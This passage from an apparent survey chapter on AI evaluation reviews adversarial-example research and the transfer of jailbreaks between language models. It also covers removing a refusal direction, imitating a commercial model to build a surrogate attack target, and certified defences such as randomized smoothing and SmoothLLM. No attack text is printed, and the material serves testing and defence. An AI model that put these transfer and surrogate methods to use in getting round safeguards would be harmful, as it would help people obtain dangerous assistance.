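Forecasts of rare failures don't explain why one prompt succeeds where a similar one fails. Supporters of a fourth view argue that the two prompts may not be similar in the ways that affect the model's behavior. Evaluators measure similarity in human terms, by counting changed pixels or characters or by asking whether two texts mean the same thing. But a model responds to features it learned in training, and inputs that look alike to a person can differ greatly in these features. Its behavior might then change gradually with the features, even though it seems to jump when evaluators measure distance in pixels.

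The main evidence for this view is that many attacks transfer between models, which would be surprising if failures were random quirks of individual models.

### Images that look mislabeled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry something in a photograph looks. Suppose a classifier has to separate two kinds of image, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each image.

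A useful feature can fail the second test. If the average is 0.9 and an invisible change can shift *f* by 2 in either direction, an attacker can lower the average to −1.1, and the feature then points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To find out whether networks rely on such features, the team built a training set that looks mislabeled. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and picked a new category for each one at random. They changed each image's pixels slightly until an ordinary network put it in the new category, then gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat." They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

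A person could learn nothing from this training set, because the labels have almost nothing to do with what the images show. The new network still classified 63.3 percent of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original images.

In a second version, the new category followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be relabeled as a cat. Learning from the visible content would now lead to wrong answers, but the network still got 43.7 percent right. With photographs from a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection, accuracy was 87.9 percent in the first version and 64.4 percent in the second.

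These networks must have learned from the small changes, so the changes contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats. In the random version, a little visible information may have come in with the changes. That can't explain the result under the fixed rule, where the visible information points to the wrong category. The new network did learn indirectly from the first one, whose judgments determined which change went with which label. But the images could pass on only the patterns in the changes, and these patterns helped the new network classify photographs it had never seen.

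In a companion experiment, the team rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by an attack-resistant network. A network given ordinary training on these images also resisted some attacks. This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment, and their network classified 42.2 percent of attacked images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness steps. At 8 steps it classified only 2.0 percent correctly, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on attacked images. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the training images alone do not determine which features a network learns.

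### Distance in the model's own terms

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a simple case in which the mismatch between two measures of distance fully accounts for the vulnerability. The data come from two bell curves, one for each label, and the classifier is the most accurate one possible. Suppose each input has two independent coordinates. The first averages 1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance:

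score = 1 · *x*₁ + 200 · *x*₂

A typical input with the first label scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker can flip the decision by lowering the second coordinate by slightly more than 0.025 or the first by slightly more than 5, which is 200 times as far. This classifier looks erratic to a person who cannot see changes smaller than 0.1. But the two changes are 2.5 and 5 standard deviations, neither of which is small. The Lipschitz constant is about 200 in ordinary distance but only about 2.2 when distance is measured in standard deviations.

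Using the second coordinate also raises the classifier's accuracy from about 84.1 to 98.7 percent. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, since the features involved are fragile only under "a human-selected notion of similarity."

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. To find them, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of a network from different random starting points. An attack on the original that changes a feature networks generally learn should change the copies' answers too. When pixels could change by up to 3 steps, 39.6 percent of the successful attacks hardly affected the copies. At 8 steps, the share was 0.2 percent. They call attacks that affect only one network "adversarial bugs".

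These bugs are also unstable. The team built a set of images to fool one network but not its copies, then slightly cropped, rotated or recolored them. About 86 percent went back to their original label, while 95 percent of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong one. A network trained on the bugs with their wrong labels did little or no better than guessing on normal photographs. The smallest adversarial changes therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that networks share. The experiments covered only small image classifiers, so the proportions may differ in other models.

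*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection. If the invisible features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. The paper concludes that they are not as useful.

### Which patterns may be projected

If networks use patterns that people cannot see, it is unclear whether anyone should rely on those patterns for new cases. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue," which imply different colors after that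 date. People use "green" to predict the color of new emeralds and would never use "grue," but it is hard to say what justifies this. The roundabout definition of "grue" does not justify it, because someone who started with words like "grue" could define "green" in an equally roundabout way.

Goodman concluded that the preference rests on established habit. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors, which is some reason to trust those properties. Buckner points out that this does not make other properties unsuitable. Networks have a different starting point and may detect real patterns that people cannot see. Similarly, many animals have four kinds of color receptor, so a bird may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people.

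A tester who extends a result to untested inputs is also projecting. The tester judges those inputs similar to the tested ones by some set of features, and the model may be using a different set.

Buckner holds that some patterns that predict well are artifacts rather than real patterns. Artifacts arise from an interaction between the world and the instrument that records it. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, but the scene contained no flare. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras, a kind of visual disturbance, only in one forest on a cycling route, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

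Buckner suggests ways to tell artifacts from real patterns. If very different methods all detect the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. Another test is to intervene and see what else changes. Medicine that stopped the aura would not change the forest, whereas changing a real property of the forest would have further effects there. Buckner adds that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flares.

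The distinction matters less to a tester than to a scientist, because a tester wants to know what the model will do. An artifact that appears in every network of a certain type is still a regularity, so failures that depend on it will recur in those networks, though they may not occur in a network with a different design.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial changes work through interference between features. Each layer of a network holds information as a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that every feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Because most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than *n* features by letting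 their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

The overlap has a cost. If feature *i* has direction *f*ᵢ and is active with strength *a*ᵢ, it produces a false signal for feature *j* of size

*a*ᵢ · (*f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ)

where the part in parentheses measures how much the two directions overlap. Few features are normally active at once, so a network can learn to ignore weak signals. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, choosing ones whose overlaps all push the target the same way. If 200 features each have a strength of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.1, each contributes only 0.005, but together they contribute 1. The adding up is the same as in Goodfellow's linear explanation, with stored features in place of pixels.

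Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on tiny networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rare the features were. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced their superposition, so superposition and robustness each affected the other.

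The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Versions trained to resist attacks appeared to have less superposition, judging by how accurately a second network could break their internal activity down into separate features. Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the stronger of two attacks activated 2.8 times as many, but the weaker one activated only 2 percent more. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot tell how much superposition contributes in real networks, because they cannot adjust it directly there.

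They also interpret the mislabeled images differently, arguing that a network trained on these images can classify normal photographs because the small changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. Both explanations trace the failure to how a network represents the image, but they differ on whether the invisible pattern is a real feature of cats or a by-product of how the network stores features, which would make it an artifact in Buckner's sense. Superposition can explain transfer only if separately trained networks overlap their features in similar ways.

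### Jailbreaks that carry over

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation of transfer by training five types of network on the mislabeled images made with the fixed rule. The types that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network. One would expect this if attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak and sent each of the 10,329 inputs ten times to each of 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The team defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores and its success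 as the highest of them.

They measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they recorded each model's internal representation four fifths of the way through its layers, then found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity score is the number of these neighbors that the two models share, divided by the number that appear on at least one model's list. If they share 50 out of 100, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Two models can store information in different forms and still get a high score, because the score depends only on which prompts are neighbors.

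For each of the 380 ways to pair a source model with a different target model, the team calculated how well strength on the source predicted success on the target, then averaged the two directions. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity is not the only cause. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

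The evidence is somewhat weaker than the count of 380 pairs makes it look. Averaging leaves 190 distinct results, all from 20 models in three families. The team also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. Related models often learn from the same data, which could cause both the similar representations and the shared weaknesses.

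An experiment with models from different families addresses the last problem. The team trained a student model to imitate a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and never sent the teacher a harmful request. To preserve the student's own safety training, they mixed in refusals the student had written beforehand. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the average number of shared neighbors rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100.

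Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs the team tried, whether they came from the fixed set or were newly optimized against the student. An attacker could therefore use harmless conversations with a commercial model to build a better practice target. But the experiment does not show that the change in representations caused the improvement, since imitation also changes how a student writes and behaves. Similarity rose early in training and then leveled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. The team suggests this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

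Refusal may have a fairly simple internal form that many models share. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Angell and colleagues, found that refusal in several open models depends on a single direction in their internal representations. Removing that direction restored abilities that safety training was supposed to suppress, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. If jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction, prompts with very different wordings could succeed for the same reason. The full picture is probably more complicated, since later research cited in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's representation of whether a request is harmful was partly separate from its refusal.

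### Predictions from outputs alone

Models can sometimes be compared by their answers, without looking inside them. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and used these to make a map on which models that answer alike are close together. For the 79 models with complete data, they predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed against each model from the rates for its five nearest neighbors on the map.

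Maps based on harmless prompts predicted these rates about as well as maps based on a typical category of harmful prompts, and better than assuming that every model had the average rate. A tester may therefore learn something about a model's safety without asking it for anything harmful, if someone has already tested similar models.

The map was most useful when the tester could send only a few prompts. With five randomly chosen prompts, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Counting the successful jailbreaks among those five gave 0.59. With more prompts, counting became accurate enough that the map added little.

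Defenses also transferred better between neighboring models. Helm and colleagues chose a defense that worked well on one model and applied it to others. It lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points when it came from the nearest model on the map, and by 28.6 when it came from a random model by the same provider. These figures rely on a check for refusal phrases, and with a language model as the judge, the advantage was only about one point.

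Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 100 different system prompts, and the attack success rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent across them. A rate measured under one system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate under another.

### A jailbreak inherited from an earlier model

Known failures can also persist from one version of a model to the next. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's evaluation of V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request in the test, but a jailbreak published for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on it unchanged, with a 100 percent success rate. A tester who sent only direct requests would have missed this problem, which could have been found in about 15 minutes by starting with the earlier model's known failures.

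This case is good evidence that a new model can inherit a failure, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Struppek and colleagues do not report how many older jailbreaks had stopped working. Two other simple attacks on V4-Pro each succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, so the old jailbreak may have worked because its safeguards were generally weak, rather than because the two models were closely related.

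Some attacks also work on models from different companies. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tested one on a provider that the attack's inventors had not tried. The attack raised compliance from almost zero to between 80 and 90 percent for general harmful requests and between 97 and 100 percent for requests about financial abuse. It became less effective when the researchers combined it with a language less common in training data, even though models are often less safe in such languages. Testers therefore cannot assume that an attack using two of a model's weaknesses will be stronger than an attack using only one of them. The paper describes itself as a pilot, and the languages it used were not especially rare.

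### Attacks that do not transfer

The clearest evidence against shared failures comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images to jailbreak some of these models and tested them on others. Across more than 40 models, they had great difficulty finding images that transferred broadly. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started out identical and differed only in how much further training they received, but it failed when one had one stage of training and the other had two.

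*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation that distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation. Suppose two models compute the same function, but one stores two numbers as (*a*, *b*) and the other as (*b*, *a*), and both output *a*. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first model's output by 1 and doesn't change the second's, so an attack on the internal representation can fail to transfer even between models that behave identically.

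The paper places image jailbreaks in the second group. In a vision-language model, a separate vision component turns an image into internal numbers for the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the way developers connect the two parts is critical. Text jailbreaks did transfer well between vision-language models, which fits the explanation.

These results narrow the view but do not refute it, because a model can be regular in its own features even if other models store the same features in a different form. The two models in the example would count as identical under the similarity score that Angell and colleagues used. The score may therefore help predict whether a text jailbreak will transfer, but it cannot predict whether an attack on the internal numbers will.

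Even text jailbreaks transfer inconsistently, and Angell and colleagues note that this is especially true against models with extensive safety training. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two models resisted attack and two did not, which also shows that vulnerability varies between models. An attack that succeeds on one model is therefore worth trying on another, but it may not work there.

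### Using shared failures in an evaluation

The main practical benefit for testers is that a failure in one model is evidence about related models. Suppose that 20 percent of a collection of jailbreaks work on a new model, and that its predecessor was vulnerable to 80 percent of the ones that work and 20 percent of the ones that don't. A jailbreak that worked on the predecessor then has a 50 percent chance of working on the new model, while one that failed on the predecessor has about a 6 percent chance. A tester with little time should start with the jailbreaks that worked on the predecessor. The 6 percent figure applies only to jailbreaks in the collection, not to new ones.

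*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on small ones, and whether a defense could use this. If these jailbreaks usually work on both, a company could send each prompt to a small, cheap model first and treat a harmful draft response as a warning.

Predicting which prompts a single model will treat alike is harder. Helm and colleagues needed only outputs because they were comparing whole models. A tester needs access to a model's internals to find out whether it represents two prompts alike, and outsiders rarely have that access for commercial models.

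A tester with access to a model's internal representations still has to choose a layer. Near the end of a network, inputs with almost the same representation usually get almost the same output, because little computation remains. Feature-space regularity is a safe assumption there, but it adds little to what the tester could learn from the output. In earlier layers, it would give more advance warning but is more likely to be false, since the remaining layers can still separate inputs whose representations are close. Output tests cannot replace access to the representations, because models that behave alike in every test can still differ internally, as Jiang and colleagues show.

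## The view that regularity can be trained in and certified

The views described so far concern how regular trained models already are. Supporters of a fifth view think developers should deliberately make models regular and then prove that they have succeeded. They mostly accept the evidence from adversarial examples, but point out that it usually concerns models not trained to resist attack. Their oldest method is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. This improves measured resistance but does not prove that the model is regular. A later method, randomized smoothing, changes how a system reaches its answer so that developers can prove a limit on how easily the answer can change.

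### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters *θ* to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average error on the worst allowed alteration of each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state the goal as

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

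Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, *L* measures the error of the network *f*, and *δ* is a change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so the training program uses a quick attack instead. Starting from a small random change, it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, moves each value two brightness steps in that direction, and brings any that exceed the limit back to it. After ten rounds, it adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

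RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks on CIFAR-10 with a standard set of four attacks, plus stronger ones where researchers have found them. The table shows the share of images that each of four networks on the leaderboard classifies correctly.

| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
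| Best network listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Small network with a proof, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best network, which still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones, so a tester who sees it classify an ordinary image correctly and expects the same under attack will be wrong about one time in five. With the undefended network, the tester would always be wrong. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the best network listed by RobustBench gets 75.22 percent of ordinary images right and 42.66 percent of attacked ones.

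Resistance also somewhat reduces a network's accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, those trained against the kind of change described above were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The top resistant network seems to have avoided most of this loss, because the undefended network in the table is only 1.1 points more accurate. But the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent of the images right, so the top resistant network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as it does.

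More computation may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90 percent accuracy under attack. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training their best network took a little over 10^21 operations, about a billionth as many.

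Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, which counts every change of up to 8 brightness steps as harmless. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of that size can make a horse look like something else. In a small study, the team showed people images altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label. A network would have to disagree with people about these images to get a perfect score.

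### What the scores leave out

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robustness, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail. RobustBench has several examples, including one network that scored 71.28 percent against the standard attacks but 64.20 percent against a stronger one, and another that fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. Adversarial training has survived such checks much better than most proposed defenses, but its scores still reflect only the failure of the attacks tried so far.

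The scores also depend on how the tester measures distance. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may be weak against large changes to a few pixels, or against rotation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 networks under several such measures and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between their average robustness and their robustness under the least favorable measure. The lower figure applies when an attacker can choose the kind of change.

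Salvatore and colleagues studied inputs far from any photograph by starting with random noise and adjusting it until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images they found varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions. Real photographs from a single category vary in only about ten by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the ones more resistant to attack classified a narrower range of images with high confidence, but even the most resistant did so for vastly more images than a person would. Adversarial training therefore makes a network's output steadier around the photographs it was trained on but leaves it unconstrained in much of the input space.

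### Voting over noisy copies

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a proof gives a lower bound. The small network in the last row of the table still classifies 32.64 percent of images correctly under attack, and a proof guarantees 32.24 percent, so no future attack of this kind can lower the score by more than 0.4 points. But this network misclassifies more than half of ordinary images. In 2019, proof methods worked only on networks that were small or whose training had limited what they could learn.

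Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around this by proving a theorem about a voting system built from the network. The system makes many copies of an image and adds normally distributed random noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to every pixel value of each copy. The network classifies the copies, and the system returns the most common label. The theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result of the vote.

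The proof considers the worst possible network. Suppose that a share *p* of the noisy copies get the label "cat," and an attacker moves the image by a distance *r* in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The attacker gains most if the network labels everything on the near side of a flat boundary "cat" and everything beyond it "dog," with the boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For a share *p* of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be at a distance of *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image. After the move, the share of copies labeled "cat" is

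Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*)

Every other network with the same *p* leaves at least this many. The share stays above one half, and "cat" keeps its majority, as long as

*r* < *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

If the noise is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99 percent of the noisy copies are labeled "cat," the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), which is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The guaranteed share of copies labeled "cat" falls gradually within that radius, to about 91 percent after a move of 0.5 and about 63 percent after a move of 1.0.

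This is the rule of dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant, applied to a system whose constant is known in advance. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the voting share changes by at most 1/*σ* per unit of distance. The constant in the example is therefore 2, and dividing the margin of 2.326 by 2 gives the same radius. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, which can be as steep as any undefended one, because averaging over the noise makes the system smooth.

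Smoothing also gives noise tests a new use. A network that passes one may still fail on a tiny chosen change, but the same test proves how the vote will classify the changed input. For a color photograph 224 pixels wide, noise of 0.5 has a typical total length of about 194, or 167 times the guaranteed radius.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Larger radii take many more copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. One of their systems labeled about 67 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly, and they proved that 49 percent would keep a correct label under any change of length up to 0.5. For changes of up to 2.0, their best system guaranteed this for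 only 19 percent and was right about 57 percent of unaltered photographs. Adding more noise extends the radius but also obscures the picture.

### The limits of the radius

The guarantee covers only distance measured as the straight-line length of the change. A length of 1.16 is enough to change one pixel value completely, or 1,000 of them by about nine brightness steps each. But a color photograph 224 pixels wide contains about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by a single step has a length of 1.52, which is outside the radius. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet with a change of about that size per pixel. The theorem does not guarantee that the vote would withstand such a change, although it might well do so. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can be a much larger change in straight-line length, although a person would hardly notice.

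The guarantee also covers only the vote, so a company that certified the voting system but deployed the network alone, to avoid classifying every image many times, would have no guarantee. The theorem does not show that the label is right, since a system that labeled every image a cat would have an unlimited radius. When the vote is close, the practical version of the system declines to answer, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to force it to decline even within the radius.

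Software errors can undermine other kinds of proof. Talluri describes a study by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A certificate from such a program depends on correct code as well as correct mathematics.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, investigated how large a model has to be if it is to be smooth without a vote. Suppose it must fit *n* training examples with *d* coordinates each, and the labels are partly random. About *n* parameters are usually enough to fit the labels. But if a model with *p* parameters fits them more closely than anyone could without memorizing some of the randomness, its Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of

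√(*nd*/*p*)

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples of 100 coordinates each, a model with 10,000 parameters would have a constant of at least about 10. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take a million parameters, which is *nd*.

The proof relies on the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data, so it is very unlikely to match many random labels. For a single function with Lipschitz constant *K*, the chance of matching all *n* labels is at most about e^(−*nd*/*K*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* functions that differ enough to matter. The chance that any of them matches is therefore tiny unless *p* is at least about *nd*/*K*², and solving for *K* gives the bound.

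The result sets a minimum size for smooth models, but training may still produce a steep function, however far above that minimum the model is. Smoothness doesn't guarantee good answers either. To show that about *nd* parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that has a smooth bump at each training example and is zero everywhere else. It fits the training data perfectly and is not steep anywhere, but it outputs zero for almost every new input.

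The bound also has conditions that real models may not meet. It does not apply if training stops before the model starts to memorize the randomness, and Bubeck and Sellke mention experiments in which stopping early improved robustness. They also assume that the data spread out in a particular way, an assumption that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes. They estimate that robust ImageNet classifiers need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most a billion. The estimate relies on a guess about the effective number of dimensions in photographs, and they call this part of the discussion "highly speculative."

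Explicit constants make the theorem harder to apply. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version in which, for a model that beats the noise level by 0.1, the bound applies with 95 percent confidence only once there are about 2.4 million training examples, and it includes a factor of about 0.0002. This makes the theorem more useful for showing how the required size grows than for calculating the size of a particular model. Because the theorem concerns numerical inputs, the large size of today's language models is not evidence that they behave smoothly over text.

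### Voting over altered prompts

Gaussian noise cannot be added to a sentence, so *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes characters at random instead. The defense makes several copies of a prompt, replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the language model. A judge then labels each response as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful responses. Otherwise, it returns a harmless one.

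Some attacks add an optimized string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The idea for the defense came from the observation that changing a tenth of the suffix often made these attacks fail. Without a defense, one gradient attack of this type succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and 51 percent of requests to Llama 2, two open models. When the defense used more than six copies of each prompt, the attack succeeded on less than 1 percent for both. Against an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, the defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defense also made the models less useful. In one setting, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

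Robey and colleagues also give a certificate, which depends on an assumption about the attack. They call a suffix *k*-unstable if it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, one can calculate the probability *α* that a randomly altered copy is harmless, because it is just the probability that enough of the changes land in the suffix. The chance that the vote over *N* copies defeats the attack is then

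Σ (*N* choose *t*) · *α*^*t* · (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *t*)

where the sum runs over every *t* from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*.

Cohen and colleagues guaranteed robustness against every change within a radius without needing this assumption. The guarantee here covers only attacks that are fragile in the specified way, which an attacker need not use. Taken literally, the assumption is also very strong, because it implies that any other suffix of the same length that works on that request must be almost identical to the first.

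The assumption is hard to avoid because text tolerates so little noise. A majority vote over altered copies is certain to give the same result for two inputs only if their copies overlap enough. Suppose each copy blanks out every character with probability *q*, and 99 percent of the copies of one prompt get a refusal. If a second prompt differs in *s* characters, its copies match the first prompt's only when all *s* are blank, which happens with probability *q*^*s*. At least *q*^*s* − 0.01 of the second prompt's copies must therefore get a refusal, so a guaranteed majority requires *q*^*s* to exceed 0.51. The system would have to blank out more than half of the prompt to cover a difference of one character, and more than 99 percent to cover a suffix of 100 characters. Replacing characters at random does little better. A request with half of its characters missing usually isn't readable, whereas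 a photograph is still recognizable under noise far larger than the attack.

### A weaker assumption about attacks

Later work has tried to make the assumption more realistic, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still presents the certificate in its original form. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declines roughly exponentially as the number of changes grows, rather than dropping to zero after a certain number. They therefore assume only that a suffix with at least *k* changed characters still works with probability at most *ε*.

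Their main example is a company that wants to stop a gradient attack on Llama 2 at least 95 percent of the time. The fitted success rate after *k* random replacements is

0.292 · e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

which falls below 5 percent at six replacements, so the company sets *k* = 6 and *ε* = 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense replaces 24 at random. At least six land in the suffix about 97.8 percent of the time. Multiplying by 0.95 gives an *α* of at least 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, and the formula then gives a success probability above 99.99 percent. Two copies would already give 99.5 percent, because the defense treats a tie as harmless.

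These percentages are probably too optimistic, because the 5 percent is an average over many suffixes and the formula needs a limit for each one. If 95 percent of suffixes never survived six changes and the other 5 percent always did, the average would still be 5 percent, but the vote would fail against the durable suffixes no matter how many copies it used. The defense would then work 95 percent of the time instead of 99.99 percent, and less often if attackers looked for durable suffixes. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3 percent instead of zero, which a small group of durable suffixes would produce, although mistakes by the judge could cause this too.

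Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, and it was no more successful than the ordinary one. But Tramèr and colleagues showed that such checks can be too weak when a defense's own inventors run them. The new certificate also relies on data from two 7-billion-parameter models, both released in 2023. It is more realistic than the original, but it is still a conditional statement about known attacks.

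### Certificates over a declared set of prompts

A tester can avoid assumptions about attacks by stating in advance which prompts a guarantee covers. Suppose a developer lists 200 harmful requests, 50 ways of phrasing a request and 100 opening sentences, which combine into a million prompts. The developer draws 1,000 of them at random and finds no harmful responses. By the rule of three, the developer can then be 95 percent confident that a prompt drawn at random from the million has less than a 0.3 percent chance of producing a harmful response. Unlike most benchmark prompts, these are a random sample of a set that anyone can inspect.

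Such a certificate is valid for any model, however irregular, and requires no access to its internals. But it limits only the average rate of harmful responses over the declared set. Up to about 3,000 of the million prompts could still produce a harmful response every time, and an attacker needs only one. Randomized smoothing turns an average into a guarantee for a single input because the system returns the answer that wins the vote. An ordinary chatbot answers the prompt it receives without a vote, so an average over similar prompts does not limit its response to that prompt.

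A developer can test every prompt in a small set. Putting 100 requests into each of the eight grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues compared makes only 800 prompts. Sampling many answers to each prompt would put a limit on its elicitation probability, but the developer would learn nothing certain about a ninth form.

### The problem of rewording

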